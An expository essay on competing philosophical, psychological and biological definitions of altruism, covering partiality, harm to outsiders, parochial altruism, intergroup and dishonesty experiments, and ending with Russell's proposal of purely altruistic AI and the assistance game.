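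In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer described how concern has spread from relatives to strangers and animals. He took the image of a widening circle from the historian W. E. H. Lecky, who described benevolence as first embracing the family, then a class, a nation, all humanity and finally animals. Singer thought that evolution explains how altruism began, among kin and partners in exchange, but that reasoning carried it further. A man who has to justify his conduct to his neighbours will not persuade them by saying that it benefits him, so he must offer reasons that they could accept too. Once he admits that his own interests are no more important than those of others in his tribe, he finds it hard to explain why the interests of another tribe should matter less. Singer extended the argument to animals because they also have an interest in avoiding pain.

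Batson explains concern for strangers through feeling rather than reasoning. The National Humanities Center essay supports the view that empathy for strangers extends the parental instinct that keeps children alive. This explanation is compatible with Singer's, but the two imply different limits. People should empathise most easily with beings that remind them of a child in need, whereas Singer's argument applies equally to an ugly animal or to someone who will be born in three hundred years.

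The image of a steadily growing circle oversimplifies history. Many societies gave their ancestors' wishes more weight than most people in rich countries do today, so some beings have come to count for less while others have been included. Singer's argument shows that we need a reason to exclude a being, and that "it is not one of us" is a poor one, but it does not show that everyone inside the circle has the same claim on each helper.

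### Equal claims and partiality

Kraut describes a lifeguard who can swim north to one group of drowning people or south to a much larger group. Her friend is in the northern group. Suppose that there are two people to the north and five to the south, and that she gives her friend's life a weight of *w* and every other life a weight of 1. She will swim north if

*w* + 1 > 5,

which means that *w* must be more than 4. A consequentialist, who judges acts by the total good they produce, sets *w* at 1 and sends her south.

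A lifeguard who saves her friend rather than strangers can still care about the strangers for their own sake, and may be horrified at having to leave them. If she gives them any weight above zero, she can be altruistic towards them. So favouring friends does not show that someone denies other people's standing. Granting a being standing also does not commit us to giving it an equal claim. Someone may think that a mouse's pain matters for the mouse's sake and still think that she should save a child before a mouse.

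Singer asks for *equal consideration of interests*, which means giving the same weight to similar interests, whoever has them. This does not require treating a mouse and a child alike. They have similar interests in avoiding a pain of the same intensity, but the child may have a much greater interest in going on living, because death would cut short her plans and relationships.

Defenders of partiality think that even similar interests can have unequal claims on a particular person. Kraut offers a weaker idea of impartiality, which requires only that the same rules apply to everyone. A rule that lets all lifeguards favour their friends would satisfy it. He also points to a division of responsibility, in which adults normally look after themselves, their children and their friends, and may not take charge of a stranger's life without permission. Consequentialists can accept part of this division,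 but only as an efficient way to produce good results, since people usually know best what they and those close to them need.

A rule that lets everyone favour the people close to them gives everyone the same freedom but doesn't benefit everyone equally. A swimmer with no friends gains nothing from a lifeguard's freedom to save her own friends first, and neither does an animal without an owner or a person not yet born. Partiality is easier to defend when somebody also has the job of helping those nobody would choose to favour.

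The basis for the partiality also matters. In one of Kraut's examples, a man gives to cancer research because his mother died of cancer, although another charity might do more good. Kraut defends the gift as an expression of lasting love. In another example, a woman on her way to a meeting that will prevent many drownings passes a drowning child. The child and the people the meeting would save are all strangers to her, but the child's cries move her more. Kraut finds it plausible that a long and meaningful bond can properly guide whom we help, but that a brief reaction to a stranger's cries cannot.

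## Helping a group at the expense of outsiders

A lifeguard who swims to her friend leaves other people in a danger she did not cause. But help can also make outsiders worse off than if the helper had done nothing. Suppose a farmer digs a ditch to drain the flooded field of a neighbour who can never repay her. She loses £1,000 by neglecting her own farm, and he saves a crop worth £6,000. But the water runs onto a downstream farmer's land and destroys a crop worth £8,000.

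In thousands of pounds, the helper's net cost *c* is 1, the recipient's benefit *b* is 6 and the outsider's loss *d* is 8. The total effect is

*b* − *c* − *d* = 6 − 1 − 8 = −3.

If the water destroyed only £3,000 of crops, the total would be £6,000 − £1,000 − £3,000 = +£2,000. Digging the ditch is behaviourally altruistic in both cases, and if she did it for her neighbour's sake, it is psychologically altruistic too. If nobody compensates the downstream farmer, economists call the loss a negative externality.

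### Weighing gains against losses

An act is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Neither version of the ditch qualifies. No behaviourally altruistic act can qualify if we measure in goods and money, because the helper always ends up with less. The condition is more useful here if we apply it to everyone except the helper, who chose to bear her loss.

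In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed less demanding tests, which people now usually treat as a single test. An act passes the Kaldor–Hicks test if those who gain from it *could* compensate everyone who loses and still be better off. In the worse case, the neighbour would need £9,000 to repay both farmers but gained only £6,000. In the milder case, he would need £4,000, which would leave him with £2,000.

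| Ditch | Helper | Neighbour | Downstream farmer | Total | Pareto improvement? | Passes Kaldor–Hicks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It destroys £8,000 of crops | −1 | +6 | −8 | −3 | No | No |
| It destroys £3,000 of crops | −1 | +6 | −3 | +2 | No | Yes |
| It destroys £3,000 of crops, and the neighbour repays the downstream farmer | −1 | +3 | 0 | +2 | Only if we leave out the helper | Yes |
| It destroys £3,000 of crops, and the neighbour repays both farmers | 0 | +2 | 0 | +2 | Yes | Yes |

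An act can pass the Kaldor–Hicks test even if the winners never compensate the losers. The downstream farmer is still £3,000 poorer if the neighbour keeps all his gains. Defenders of the test answer that if a community applies it to many decisions, most people will gain more than they lose over the years. This is less convincing when the same people always bear the losses, as farmers downstream would. The test also measures gains and losses in money, not well-being. A loss of £3,000 might force a poor farmer to give up her farm, while a rich neighbour might hardly notice a gain of £6,000.

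Actual compensation removes the loss, but who pays it affects whether the help is altruistic. If the helper repays the downstream farmer herself, her net cost rises from £1,000 to £4,000. If the neighbour repays everyone, the helper's cost falls to zero and her help with the ditch is no longer behaviourally altruistic, though her motive may be the same.

Paying for damage does not always make it acceptable, since the downstream farmer might have refused to sell the crop at any price. A person can also act rightly and still owe compensation. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker in a blizzard who breaks into a cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. Most people would say he may do this but should pay for the furniture afterwards.

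### Harming people and failing to help them

The downstream farmer could lose the same crop even if nobody digs a ditch. Suppose the flood has reached both fields, and the helper lends her only pump to her neighbour. She saves his £6,000 crop, but the downstream farmer loses an £8,000 crop that the pump could have saved.

The downstream farmer is £8,000 worse off than if the helper had lent the pump downstream, but no worse off than if the helper had done nothing. If *d* is to measure harm, we should compare the act with doing nothing, even though we measure the helper's own cost against her best alternative. By that comparison, *d* is 8 for the ditch and zero for the pump.

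Many philosophers think the duty not to harm people is stricter than the duty to benefit them. In a 1967 article, Philippa Foot imagined a hospital that could save five patients by making a gas, but making it would release fumes that would kill another patient who couldn't be moved. She thought it would be wrong to make the gas. But she thought doctors could give a scarce drug to five patients who each need a fifth of the dose instead of to one who needs all of it.

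On this view, the helper may lend her pump to whichever farmer she likes, but she needs a much better justification for the ditch, and even a total of +2 may not be enough. A consequentialist would tell her to lend the pump downstream, where it would save more, and would approve of the milder ditch if she could do nothing better.

The duty not to harm can't be absolute, because almost any help inconveniences someone. Nobody thinks the neighbour's field should stay flooded just because the noise of digging would annoy a passer-by. Philosophers disagree about how much good justifies a given harm.

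Sparing an outsider from harm can be altruistic, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of the driver who takes care near a playground. Suppose the helper could pay £3,000 instead of £1,000 to dig a longer ditch that returns the water safely to the river. The total would then be 6 − 3 = +3. If she did this out of concern for the downstream farmer, she would be acting altruistically towards both farmers.

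### Consent, competition and earlier wrongs

If the downstream farmer gives free and informed consent to let the water through, the helper does not wrong that farmer, even if nobody pays for the crop. A farmer who accepts the loss for the neighbour's sake is also an altruist. The consent has to come from the person who will bear the loss, so the helper and her neighbour cannot give it themselves.

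Losses from fair competition also seem different. Suppose the helper spends her weekends improving her neighbour's market stall, and a rival stallholder loses £3,000 in sales. In *On Liberty*, Mill observed that whoever wins a contest or succeeds in a crowded profession benefits from other people's disappointment. He thought society should interfere only when the winner uses means such as force or fraud. The rival is free to improve his own stall, and his customers may gain from the competition. If they gain £2,000 in lower prices, the outsiders' net loss is £1,000. These points would not excuse the helper if she raised her neighbour's profits by tampering with his scales.

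An earlier wrong can weaken an outsider's claim. If the downstream farmer caused the flood by illegally blocking the river, the helper may remove the blockage even if this ruins the crop below it. But she should do no more damage than necessary. The earlier wrong also doesn't justify harming someone who had no part in it, such as the downstream farmer's brother. Yet people in conflicts between groups often hold every member of the other group responsible for what some members did.

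### How altruism and hostility could evolve together

Soldiers who risk their lives for their comrades can do enormous harm to outsiders. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) use "parochial altruism" to mean hostility towards other groups that leaves the individual worse off but benefits the rest of their own group. Like altruism in general, this is hard to explain by natural selection. People who are hostile to outsiders also miss chances to trade and share risks with them.

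Choi and Bowles simulated a population of 20 groups, each with 26 adults, under conditions meant to resemble those of early humans. Each individual was either altruistic or not, and either tolerant or "parochial", meaning hostile to other groups. According to their *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, everyone began as a tolerant non-altruist, so the other types had to arise by mutation. Each generation went through the following steps:

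1. Each group met another group. The more parochial members either group had, the more likely the meeting was to be hostile.
2. A hostile meeting could become a war. Only parochial altruists fought, and war was more likely when one group had a much larger share of them than the other.
3. Each fighter had a 14% chance of dying. If one side won, some of the losing group's survivors died as well, and the winners' offspring took the places of the dead.
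4. Within each group, every altruist paid 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 members shared equally. People then had children in proportion to their payoffs, and some of the children moved to other groups.

For example, suppose that parochial altruists make up 60% of one group and 40% of another. If the groups' meeting is hostile, the chance of war is the difference between these shares, 20%. If war breaks out, the stronger group has a 60% chance of winning, and otherwise the war is a draw. If the stronger group wins, half of the weaker group's survivors die.

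Altruism and parochialism both leave the individual worse off. An altruist gives up 0.01 and gets back less than 0.001. In a peaceful meeting, a tolerant person gains 0.001 from each tolerant member of the other group, up to a total of 0.026, while a parochial person gains nothing. Fighters also risk dying. Choi and Bowles calculate that a parochial altruist would leave more offspring if she were tolerant or non-altruistic, even after accounting for her group's greater risk of losing a war.

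The simulated population nevertheless spent most of its time in one of two conditions. In the peaceful one, about 4% of people were parochial altruists and 24% of meetings between groups were hostile. In the warlike one, two-thirds were parochial altruists and three-quarters of meetings were hostile. The change from peace to war could take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. In the warlike condition, war killed 3.6% of the population per generation, less than a third of the share that Choi and Bowles cite from archaeological and ethnographic evidence.

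Parochial altruists succeed in the simulation for much the same reason altruism spreads among relatives. Groups avoid wars with equally strong opponents, so the winners are usually groups with many parochial altruists. The gains from fighting therefore go mainly to other parochial altruists, at the expense of groups with fewer of them.

Choi and Bowles argue that genes for these traits could have evolved together if they existed, but they do not claim that such genes exist. They point out that upbringing and teaching can redirect or override hostility to other groups.

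The finding that neither trait could have survived alone may also depend on the simulation's assumptions. Choi and Bowles left out another way for altruism to spread, in which successful groups send out more emigrants, and they describe their assumptions as quite unfavourable to altruism. They also assumed that tolerant altruists never fight, even when another group attacks. But a person can defend her village without hating outsiders. If tolerant altruists in the simulation could do the same, hostility might matter less to the group's success.

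### Helping one's own group without hurting another

A soldier's sacrifice may come from love of his own side, hatred of the other side or both. In 2008, the psychologists Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv designed a game to separate these motives. Weisel and Böhm describe this game in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups* (2015) and add a version in which players can help the other group.

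In Weisel and Böhm's experiments, two groups of three people play each other. Each person can keep some money or contribute it to a pool that benefits her group. In the simplest game, the only pool also harms the other group. The game by Halevy and colleagues adds a second pool that benefits her group just as much without affecting the other group. In Weisel and Böhm's new version, one pool benefits only her group and the other benefits both groups.

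The table shows the effects of each choice in an imaginary case where the money is worth 2 euros to the player if she keeps it, and 1 euro to each of the three members of her group if she contributes it.

| Choice | Player | Her two teammates | Three outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the money | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Help her group and harm the other | −1 | +2 | −3 | −2 |
| Help her group only | −1 | +2 | 0 | +1 |
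| Help both groups | −1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |

Harming the other group gives a player's teammates no extra benefit, so a player who chooses it over only helping her own group must want the other group to lose, or at least to fall behind. Halevy and colleagues found that people contributed about 30% of their money to the harmful pool when it was the only one, but about 6% when a second pool let them help their group without harming the other. A later experiment gave similar results, even after the groups had played several rounds in which they could help themselves only by hurting each other.

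These players belonged to groups the experimenters had just invented. Weisel and Böhm therefore recruited 395 fans of four German football clubs, including the bitter rivals Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04. Each fan could keep 40 euros or contribute them. When contributing meant harming the other group, 58% contributed. In games that offered an alternative to harming the other group, 83% did. Many fans therefore seem to have been willing to pay to help their own group but reluctant to hurt another.

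The fans were more hostile than the laboratory participants. In the game by Halevy and colleagues, 23% of the fans chose to harm the other group, but they were no more likely to harm fans of a bitter rival than fans of their own club. The rivalry did affect whether they helped the other group when doing so came at no extra cost. Of the fans who faced a bitter rival, 60% paid to help their own group but withheld the benefit from the other.

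Weisel and Böhm repeated the experiment with 1,550 students who supported mainstream German parties. Some played against supporters of the NPD, a far-right party whose moral views the students strongly rejected. About half of those who contributed chose to harm the NPD supporters, even though they could have helped their own group without doing so. When the choice was between helping both groups and helping only their own, 85% of contributors helped only their own.

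Most people avoided causing losses, but many would not provide a free benefit to opponents. This pattern resembles the distinction between harming and failing to benefit, but it does not show that the distinction is morally sound. Outsiders end up 3 euros short of what they could have had whether they lose 3 euros or miss a gain of 3 euros. The stakes for the players were also low, because Weisel and Böhm paid only six randomly chosen football fans, so the 40 euros were worth about 60 cents to each fan on average.

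### Partners who lie for each other

People can also help each other at outsiders' expense by lying together. In *Collaborative Dishonesty*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021) give the example of Volkswagen engineers who worked together to falsify emissions tests. They cite an estimate that the cars' pollution caused 59 early deaths and cost $450 million in the United States alone.

Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, studied shared lies with a game for two players:

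1. The first player rolls a die in private and reports a number to the second.
2. The second player also rolls in private and reports a number.
3. If the two numbers match, each player earns that number in euros. If they differ, neither earns anything.

In *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*, each pair played 20 rounds, and the computer chose one round for payment. Honest players would match in one round out of six and earn an average of about 58 cents each per round. Two players who always reported a six would earn 6 euros each.

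Weisel and Shalvi found that the players reported far more matches than honest reporting would produce, and 48% more than people who rolled and reported alone. Blatant lying was less common when the two players did not have the same financial interest in a match. This suggests that concern for a partner was not the only reason for lying. When both players profit, the lie is closer to what biologists call mutual benefit than to altruism.

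Wouda, Bijlstra and colleagues (2017) repeated only the version with equal payoffs, so their study can't show whether partners lie more than people on their own. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* reports that they found a similar pattern but a smaller effect. FORRT, which records replications, lists the outcome as mixed. The effect of equal payoffs is also uncertain. Leib and colleagues, quoted on the blog Contabilidade Financeira (2022), list one later study in which equal payoffs made no difference and another in which they reduced lying.

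In these games, the money comes from the researchers, so the players may feel that nobody loses. Köbis and colleagues (2019) distinguish abstract victims, such as the researchers, from concrete ones, such as another participant. The meta-analysis by Leib and colleagues covered 10,923 participants in 123 experimental conditions, and found that groups lied more when their lies did not hurt a third party. This comparison is mostly between different experiments, which may have differed in other ways, but it suggests that people take some account of outsiders they can see. Leib recommends in *Scientific American* that organisations make the harm from dishonesty more prominent.

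Leib and colleagues also found that people lied more when their partners lied, and that lying increased as the games went on. Loyalty may gradually weaken the restraint that each partner would show alone, though players may also learn that lying pays.

### Whether harmful help is altruistic

Suppose the farmer knew that her ditch would destroy £8,000 of crops. Some people would deny that digging it was altruistic at all. The downstream farmer is another person too, and it seems odd to credit someone with concern for others when she shifts one person's loss onto another and makes it larger. Not calling such acts altruistic also stops groups from praising their members' sacrifices without considering the harm to outsiders.

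Schefczyk and Peacock eventually adopt a condition of this kind for what they call the ethical sense of altruism. The definition they first considered required an act to be morally permissible. They add that it must not be obligatory, because altruism is not something we owe to others. In their example, a man keeps a contract that has turned out badly for him, although he could break it with impunity. He bears a cost and the other party benefits, but his act is not altruistic in this sense because he is obliged to do what he promised.

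Whether an act counts as altruistic then depends on a moral theory, and Schefczyk and Peacock accept that people with different moral views will classify acts differently. Someone who thinks the duty not to harm is very strict will say that even the £3,000 ditch is impermissible, and so not altruistic. An act utilitarian may think it obligatory, if the farmer had no better option, and so not altruistic either. But these two people could agree about everything the farmer did, wanted and caused. It is clearer to describe their disagreement as one about right and wrong.

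A more moderate view is that harm to outsiders makes an act less altruistic. The degrees of altruism that Schefczyk and Peacock describe don't capture this, because they depend only on the cost a helper is willing to bear. We would also need to know how much she cares about the outsider. Suppose that she gives equal weight to her own and her neighbour's interests, and a weight of *v* to the downstream farmer's. She will dig the more harmful ditch only if

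6 − 1 − 8*v* > 0,

which means that *v* must be less than ⅝. For the ditch that destroys £3,000 of crops, *v* need only be less than 5/3, so she could dig it while caring about the downstream farmer as much as herself.

This gives a clear meaning to the idea that someone who digs the more harmful ditch is less altruistic, but it does not work for every helper. If she counts her neighbour's gain twice, the condition becomes 12 − 1 − 8*v* > 0, which holds for any *v* below 11/8. She might therefore dig the more harmful ditch because she cares too little about the downstream farmer or because she cares so much about her neighbour, and a single degree of altruism would not distinguish the two.

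It seems better to say that digging the ditch is fully altruistic towards the neighbour but wrong because it floods the downstream farmer. This is consistent with Kraut's point that an altruistic motive does not justify an act. Consent also supports this view, because if the farmer had freely agreed to the flooding, the ditch would have been permissible, but the helper's concern for her neighbour would have been the same.

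A raider may be devoted to his comrades and ruthless towards the villagers he robs, and his devotion may be part of why he is dangerous. If we refused to call that devotion altruism, it would be harder to describe what Choi and Bowles were trying to explain. Critics may reply that this lets a raiding party call itself altruistic, but we can avoid the misleading praise by naming the people towards whom someone is altruistic.

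The idea of degrees is still useful for judging people. Two farmers might both be willing to give up £3,000 to save a neighbour's crop. If only one would also spend the extra £2,000 to keep the water off a stranger's land, she is the more altruistic.

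## One definition or several

Some philosophers respond to hard cases such as the farmer's ditch by looking for one definition that combines the right criteria. Others keep several concepts of altruism and give each its own name.

### Goal, expected benefit and expected cost

Schefczyk and Peacock look for a single definition. They think everyday usage is too imprecise to settle what altruism is, so they adjust a proposed definition and people's judgements about cases until the two agree. The political philosopher John Rawls, from whom they borrow this method, called the result reflective equilibrium. On their psychological definition, an act is altruistic if it meets three conditions:

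- *Goal:* the helper aims to benefit someone else at her own expense.
- *Expected benefit:* she has good enough reasons to believe that the act will benefit others.
- *Expected cost:* she reasonably expects to bear a net cost.

The goal condition excludes the buyer of a charity lottery ticket. She reasonably expects to lose money and benefit charities, but her goal is to win. Schefczyk and Peacock point out that she would surely be delighted to win, even though she would then take more out of the lottery than she put in.

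They leave out the "ultimate goal" that Batson and others require, for two reasons. It is extremely hard to tell whether a goal is ultimate, since an egoist can invent a selfish explanation for even the most harrowing sacrifice. The phrase also implies that each act has only one such goal, whereas people often have several. In their example, a man gives blood both to help strangers and to have it screened for diseases. If he expects a net cost, their verdict depends on whether each goal would have been enough by itself to make him give.

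| Was the wish to help enough? | Was the wish for screening enough? | Is the donation altruistic? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | No, but the two together were | Yes, to a lower degree |
| No | Yes | No |

On the standard account, the donation in the last row could still be altruistic, because concern for the strangers only has to be one of the motives for it.

We can sometimes find out whether the wish to help was enough. If a nearby clinic offers the same screening without a donation, and the man gives blood anyway, he did not need the screening as an incentive. This is easier to establish than what he ultimately wanted, but it does not distinguish a man who cares about the strangers from one who only wants the warm glow. Schefczyk and Peacock accept this. They think it makes no difference to altruism whether people enjoy helping because they want others to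 do well or the other way around.

### Altruism as a term of praise

The three conditions only describe an act. Since Schefczyk and Peacock regard altruism as a thick concept, which also expresses approval, their ethical sense of the word adds a moral condition. They consider three versions of it:

1. The act is permissible.
2. The act is permissible but not obligatory.
3. The act is supererogatory, meaning that it is praiseworthy and goes beyond duty.

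They reject the first version because it would count a man as altruistic for keeping a contract he is obliged to keep. The third version is stricter than the second. Suppose a donor works out that world hunger would end if everyone with his income gave 5% of it, and concludes that he must give 5%. Only what he gives beyond that is supererogatory.

To test the third version, Schefczyk and Peacock imagine a father on a sinking ship. He can save himself, die saving his own child, or die saving five unrelated children. If he could not save his own child, dying for the other five would be praiseworthy. But if he can, many people think he should, and they would not praise him for choosing the five. So on the third version, whether saving the five is altruistic depends on whether he could have saved his own child. Schefczyk and Peacock think a good definition should not have this result, so they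 choose the second version.

The second version has a similar problem. In *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017), the philosopher Joe Horton imagined someone who can save a child from a collapsing building only by letting it crush her arms. Saving the child is permissible but not obligatory. Suppose she could also save a second child without further injury. Saving only one then seems wrong. On the second version, rescuing only the first child is therefore no longer altruistic, although she gives up just as much for that child as before.

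It is also doubtful that approval is part of the word's meaning. People can say that someone is "too altruistic" without contradicting themselves. Schefczyk and Peacock cite the philosopher Jean Hampton, who argued that selflessness in women is morally bad when it keeps them in an inferior social position. Schefczyk and Peacock can reply that speakers who disapprove of altruism are using the word descriptively, but then the word already has a descriptive sense in ordinary speech, which people need when they disagree about whether altruism is good.

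### Kitcher's dimensions of altruism

The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed a graded account in *The Ethical Project* (2011). He starts from the way people adjust their desires to the desires they perceive in others. Suppose a woman on a long walk has ten biscuits and a hungry companion. To decide whether she shares them altruistically, Kitcher compares what she wants with what she would want if nobody else were there. She is altruistic towards her companion if she meets four conditions:

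1. She acts on a different desire from the one she would have had alone.
2. Her new desire is closer to what she thinks he wants.
3. It changed because she noticed what he wants.
4. It did not change because she expected to get more of what she would have wanted alone.

If she shares only so that he will let her use his tent, she fails the fourth condition.

We can use a weight *w* to show how far she adjusts her desire. Alone, she would eat all the biscuits, and she thinks her companion wants eight. If she gives his desire a weight of *w* and her own a weight of 1 − *w*, the number she gives him is

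(1 − *w*) × 0 + *w* × 8 = 8*w*.

She gives him two biscuits if *w* is ¼ and four if it is ½. Kitcher calls this the intensity of her altruism, and it is one of five dimensions:

- *intensity:* how much weight she gives to the other person's desires
- *range:* which people she responds to in this way
- *scope:* in which situations she does so
- *discernment:* how well she recognises the effects of her actions on them
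- *empathetic skill:* how accurately she judges what they want.

In an example from Clavien and Chapuisat, a father ruins himself to pay for his son's law studies, not knowing that the son dreams of being a ballet dancer. In Kitcher's terms, his altruism is intense, but he lacks empathetic skill. The dimensions also separate the two reasons why a farmer might dig the more harmful ditch. She may care too little about the downstream farmer, so that her altruism is limited in range, or she may care very strongly about her neighbour, so that it is intense towards one person.

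Kitcher's definition looks very different from the standard account, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy comments that the differences diminish once we consider his explanations and conditions. His fourth condition serves much the same purpose as the requirement of an ultimate desire, so it is just as hard to check. The five dimensions also don't combine into one score. If one man is devoted to his family and ignores strangers, while another is mildly kind to everyone, Kitcher's account describes the difference without settling who is more altruistic. This seems right, because the answer depends on why we are comparing them.

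### Separate concepts for separate questions

Clavien and Chapuisat instead keep four concepts: psychological, preference, behavioural and biological altruism. They think using clear, separate terms matters more than the details of each definition. They treat psychological altruism as a special case of preference altruism, and biological altruism as a special case of behavioural altruism.

The first of these claims does not quite fit their own definitions. Unlike psychological altruism, preference altruism requires a cost, so the man who gives away a theatre ticket he cannot use may be a psychological altruist without showing preference altruism. They also count an act as psychologically altruistic only if it has no self-interested motive. This excludes the driver who slows down near a playground partly from fear of a fine, although the standard account includes her. Even a precise label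 such as "psychological altruism" therefore needs a definition.

It is also not obvious where to stop separating the concepts. Piccinini and Schulz, for example, divide psychological altruism again according to how the desire to help arose. In *Can altruism be unified?*, Ramsey agrees that biological, psychological and helping altruism share no essence, but he proposes placing them all in a common framework, an "altruism space".

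We can illustrate this idea by asking whether someone else benefits, whether the helper loses fitness, and whether the helper wants the other's good for its own sake. The answers can combine in eight ways. A worker ant benefits others and loses fitness, but does not want their good for its own sake. A mother who loves and feeds her child usually benefits the child and wants its good for its own sake, but does not lose fitness. For a nurse who gives up having children to care for orphans she loves, all three answers may be yes. We can then study how common each combination is and why. This does not show that the combinations are all forms of one thing, since we could sort any collection of acts with three questions.

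Researchers are far from agreeing on a definition. Pfattheicher and colleagues distinguish definitions by whether they emphasise intentions and motives, costs and benefits, or what society values, but do not report how many definitions mention each. They recommend no single definition and ask researchers to state which one they use and choose measures that match it.

*Defining Altruism*, the Edinburgh master's thesis, counts how many philosophers and psychologists require a cost or a benefit in their definitions. Among those who took a clear position, four of six philosophers but only one of six psychologists required a cost or risk, and five of seven philosophers but only two of six psychologists required an actual benefit. The numbers are too small to establish a difference between the disciplines, but each discipline was split on both questions, so a scholar's discipline does not reliably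 predict which definition she uses.

### How the definitions classify the same cases

The table compares six definitions. "Three conditions" is Schefczyk and Peacock's psychological definition, and "ethical" adds their requirement that the act be permissible but not obligatory. The entries are based on the assumptions that the lottery ticket wins nothing, that the mother owes her child this care, that flooding the downstream field is wrong, and that none of the human helpers, except perhaps the rescuer, reduces her own expected number of offspring.

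| Case | Standard account | Helping | Behavioural | Biological | Three conditions | Ethical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman gives to charity only for the warm glow | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A passenger leaves a book on the bus by mistake | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| A woman gives a student a lucky mascot out of concern | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| A woman buys a charity lottery ticket to win | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
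| A player punishes a free rider only to hurt him | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| A man gives away a theatre ticket he cannot use | Yes | Yes | No, or barely | No | No, or barely | No, or barely |
| A rescuer receives an unexpected reward | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| A mother takes unpaid leave to nurse her sick child, out of love | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A farmer floods an outsider's field to help her neighbour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
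| A sterile worker ant rears the queen's young | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Kitcher's account agrees with the standard account in every row.

The two definitions that depend most on the helper's state of mind classify the warm-glow donor differently. She wants families to eat, but only as a means to her own pleasure, so the standard account excludes her. Schefczyk and Peacock include her because they do not require her goal to be ultimate and do not count pleasure as a return. She might stop giving if she could get the same feeling from a pill, so the standard account is better for judging how reliable her help is.

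Two definitions exclude the mother for unrelated reasons. Biologists exclude her because nursing helps her own offspring survive. The ethical definition excludes her because she owes her child this care. Neither reason casts doubt on her love or on what she gave up. Most people would find it strange to deny that she is altruistic, which counts against using either definition in everyday use.

### Whether the dispute is only about words

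One way to test whether a dispute is merely verbal is to drop the disputed word and see whether any disagreement remains. Two researchers might disagree about whether the angry player's punishment is altruistic. If they agree that it cost her money, that it helped the free rider's later partners and that she only wanted revenge, they have nothing left to settle about that act.

But researchers also use the word to state general results, which can change with the definition. In James Andreoni's experiment separating kindness from confusion, about 75% of the students cooperated on average, and he concluded that about half of these cooperators were confused about the incentives. If altruism requires only a cost to the helper and a benefit to others, we could report that about 75% of the students were altruistic. If it also requires the goal of benefiting others, the figure falls to less than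 40%. It might fall further on the standard account, since some of the cooperators who understood the incentives may have cooperated only for the warm glow.

In biology, *What is altruism?* finds that different interpretations of altruism lead to different predictions about its evolution. For example, altruism cannot spread in groups that form at random if it must lower the actor's fitness, but it can if it is defined in Wilson's weak sense, which includes the animal that builds a wall around the shared nest.

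A change in the meaning of "altruism" can also make an argument look stronger than it is. In 2005, Herbert Gintis and colleagues wrote that biologists' explanations of altruism, including Hamilton's, were cast into doubt by experiments in which people cooperated, and punished cheats at their own expense, with no prospect of repayment. Clavien and Chapuisat object that the argument fails whichever kind of altruism the experiments show. If the experiments show that people prefer to help others, they reveal a motive but not how it evolved. If they show costly behaviour, the cost is in money over a short game, while Hamilton's theory concerns offspring over a lifetime.

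Moral judgements can also depend on the definition. Clavien and Chapuisat think that psychological altruism is most closely connected with morality, because most moral views give weight to why people act. Biological altruism has little to do with morality, since even slime moulds can be altruistic in that sense. Behavioural altruism is also a poor guide to morality. Even a consequentialist judges an act by its overall results, so a cost to the helper does not make the act better.

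The choice of definition also affects what we can blame people for. Suppose a father refuses to lose a night's sleep to care for his sick child. On the standard account, we can say he acted wrongly because he was not altruistic enough. On Schefczyk and Peacock's ethical definition, no altruistic act is obligatory, so we would have to say instead that he failed in his duty.

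## Objectives for machines that are meant to help

Two people can agree that an act is altruistic without choosing between the definitions, but engineers who want a machine to help people usually need to specify a quantity for it to maximise. Since 2016, researchers have proposed several such quantities. Nearly all measure a benefit to someone other than the machine, but they differ in how they define a benefit and whose benefit they include.

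### Russell's purely altruistic machine

The computer scientist Stuart Russell objects to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine an objective and the machine pursues it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly, so a capable machine may pursue the wrong one. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes three principles instead:

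1. The machine has only one objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. At the start, it is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its evidence about them comes ultimately from how people behave.

Russell calls a machine that follows the first principle purely altruistic. An earlier version of the principle, in Scientific American, adds that the machine "has no purpose of its own". In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell contrasts this with the novelist Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, one of which tells a robot to protect its own existence. He thinks that law is unnecessary because a machine that helps people already has a reason to stay in working order, though only as a means to helping them.

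The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also defines pure altruism by the absence of self-interested motives. A person who acts purely for someone else sets aside her own interests, whereas Russell's machine has none. A thermostat has none either, so a lack of self-interest is not enough to make something an altruist.

Russell judges benefit by what people prefer. The forum post *You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead*, which discusses his book, explains that this includes which of two whole lives someone would choose if she could experience both in advance. Serving such preferences can mean helping less. Russell thinks a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to tie a person's shoelaces, because people do not want to lose their skills and independence. He also said in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* that nobody he knows in the field expects to put a single universal set of values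 into a machine.

### The assistance game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues had already given this idea a mathematical form in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Researchers now call it the assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world, and at each step both receive the same reward,

*R*(*s*, *h*, *m*; θ).

Here *s* is the state of the world, *h* is the human's action, *m* is the machine's action, and θ stands for the human's preferences. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and revises these probabilities as it watches what she does. It chooses its actions to maximise the expected total

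E[Σ γᵗ *R*(*s*ₜ, *h*ₜ, *m*ₜ; θ)],

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

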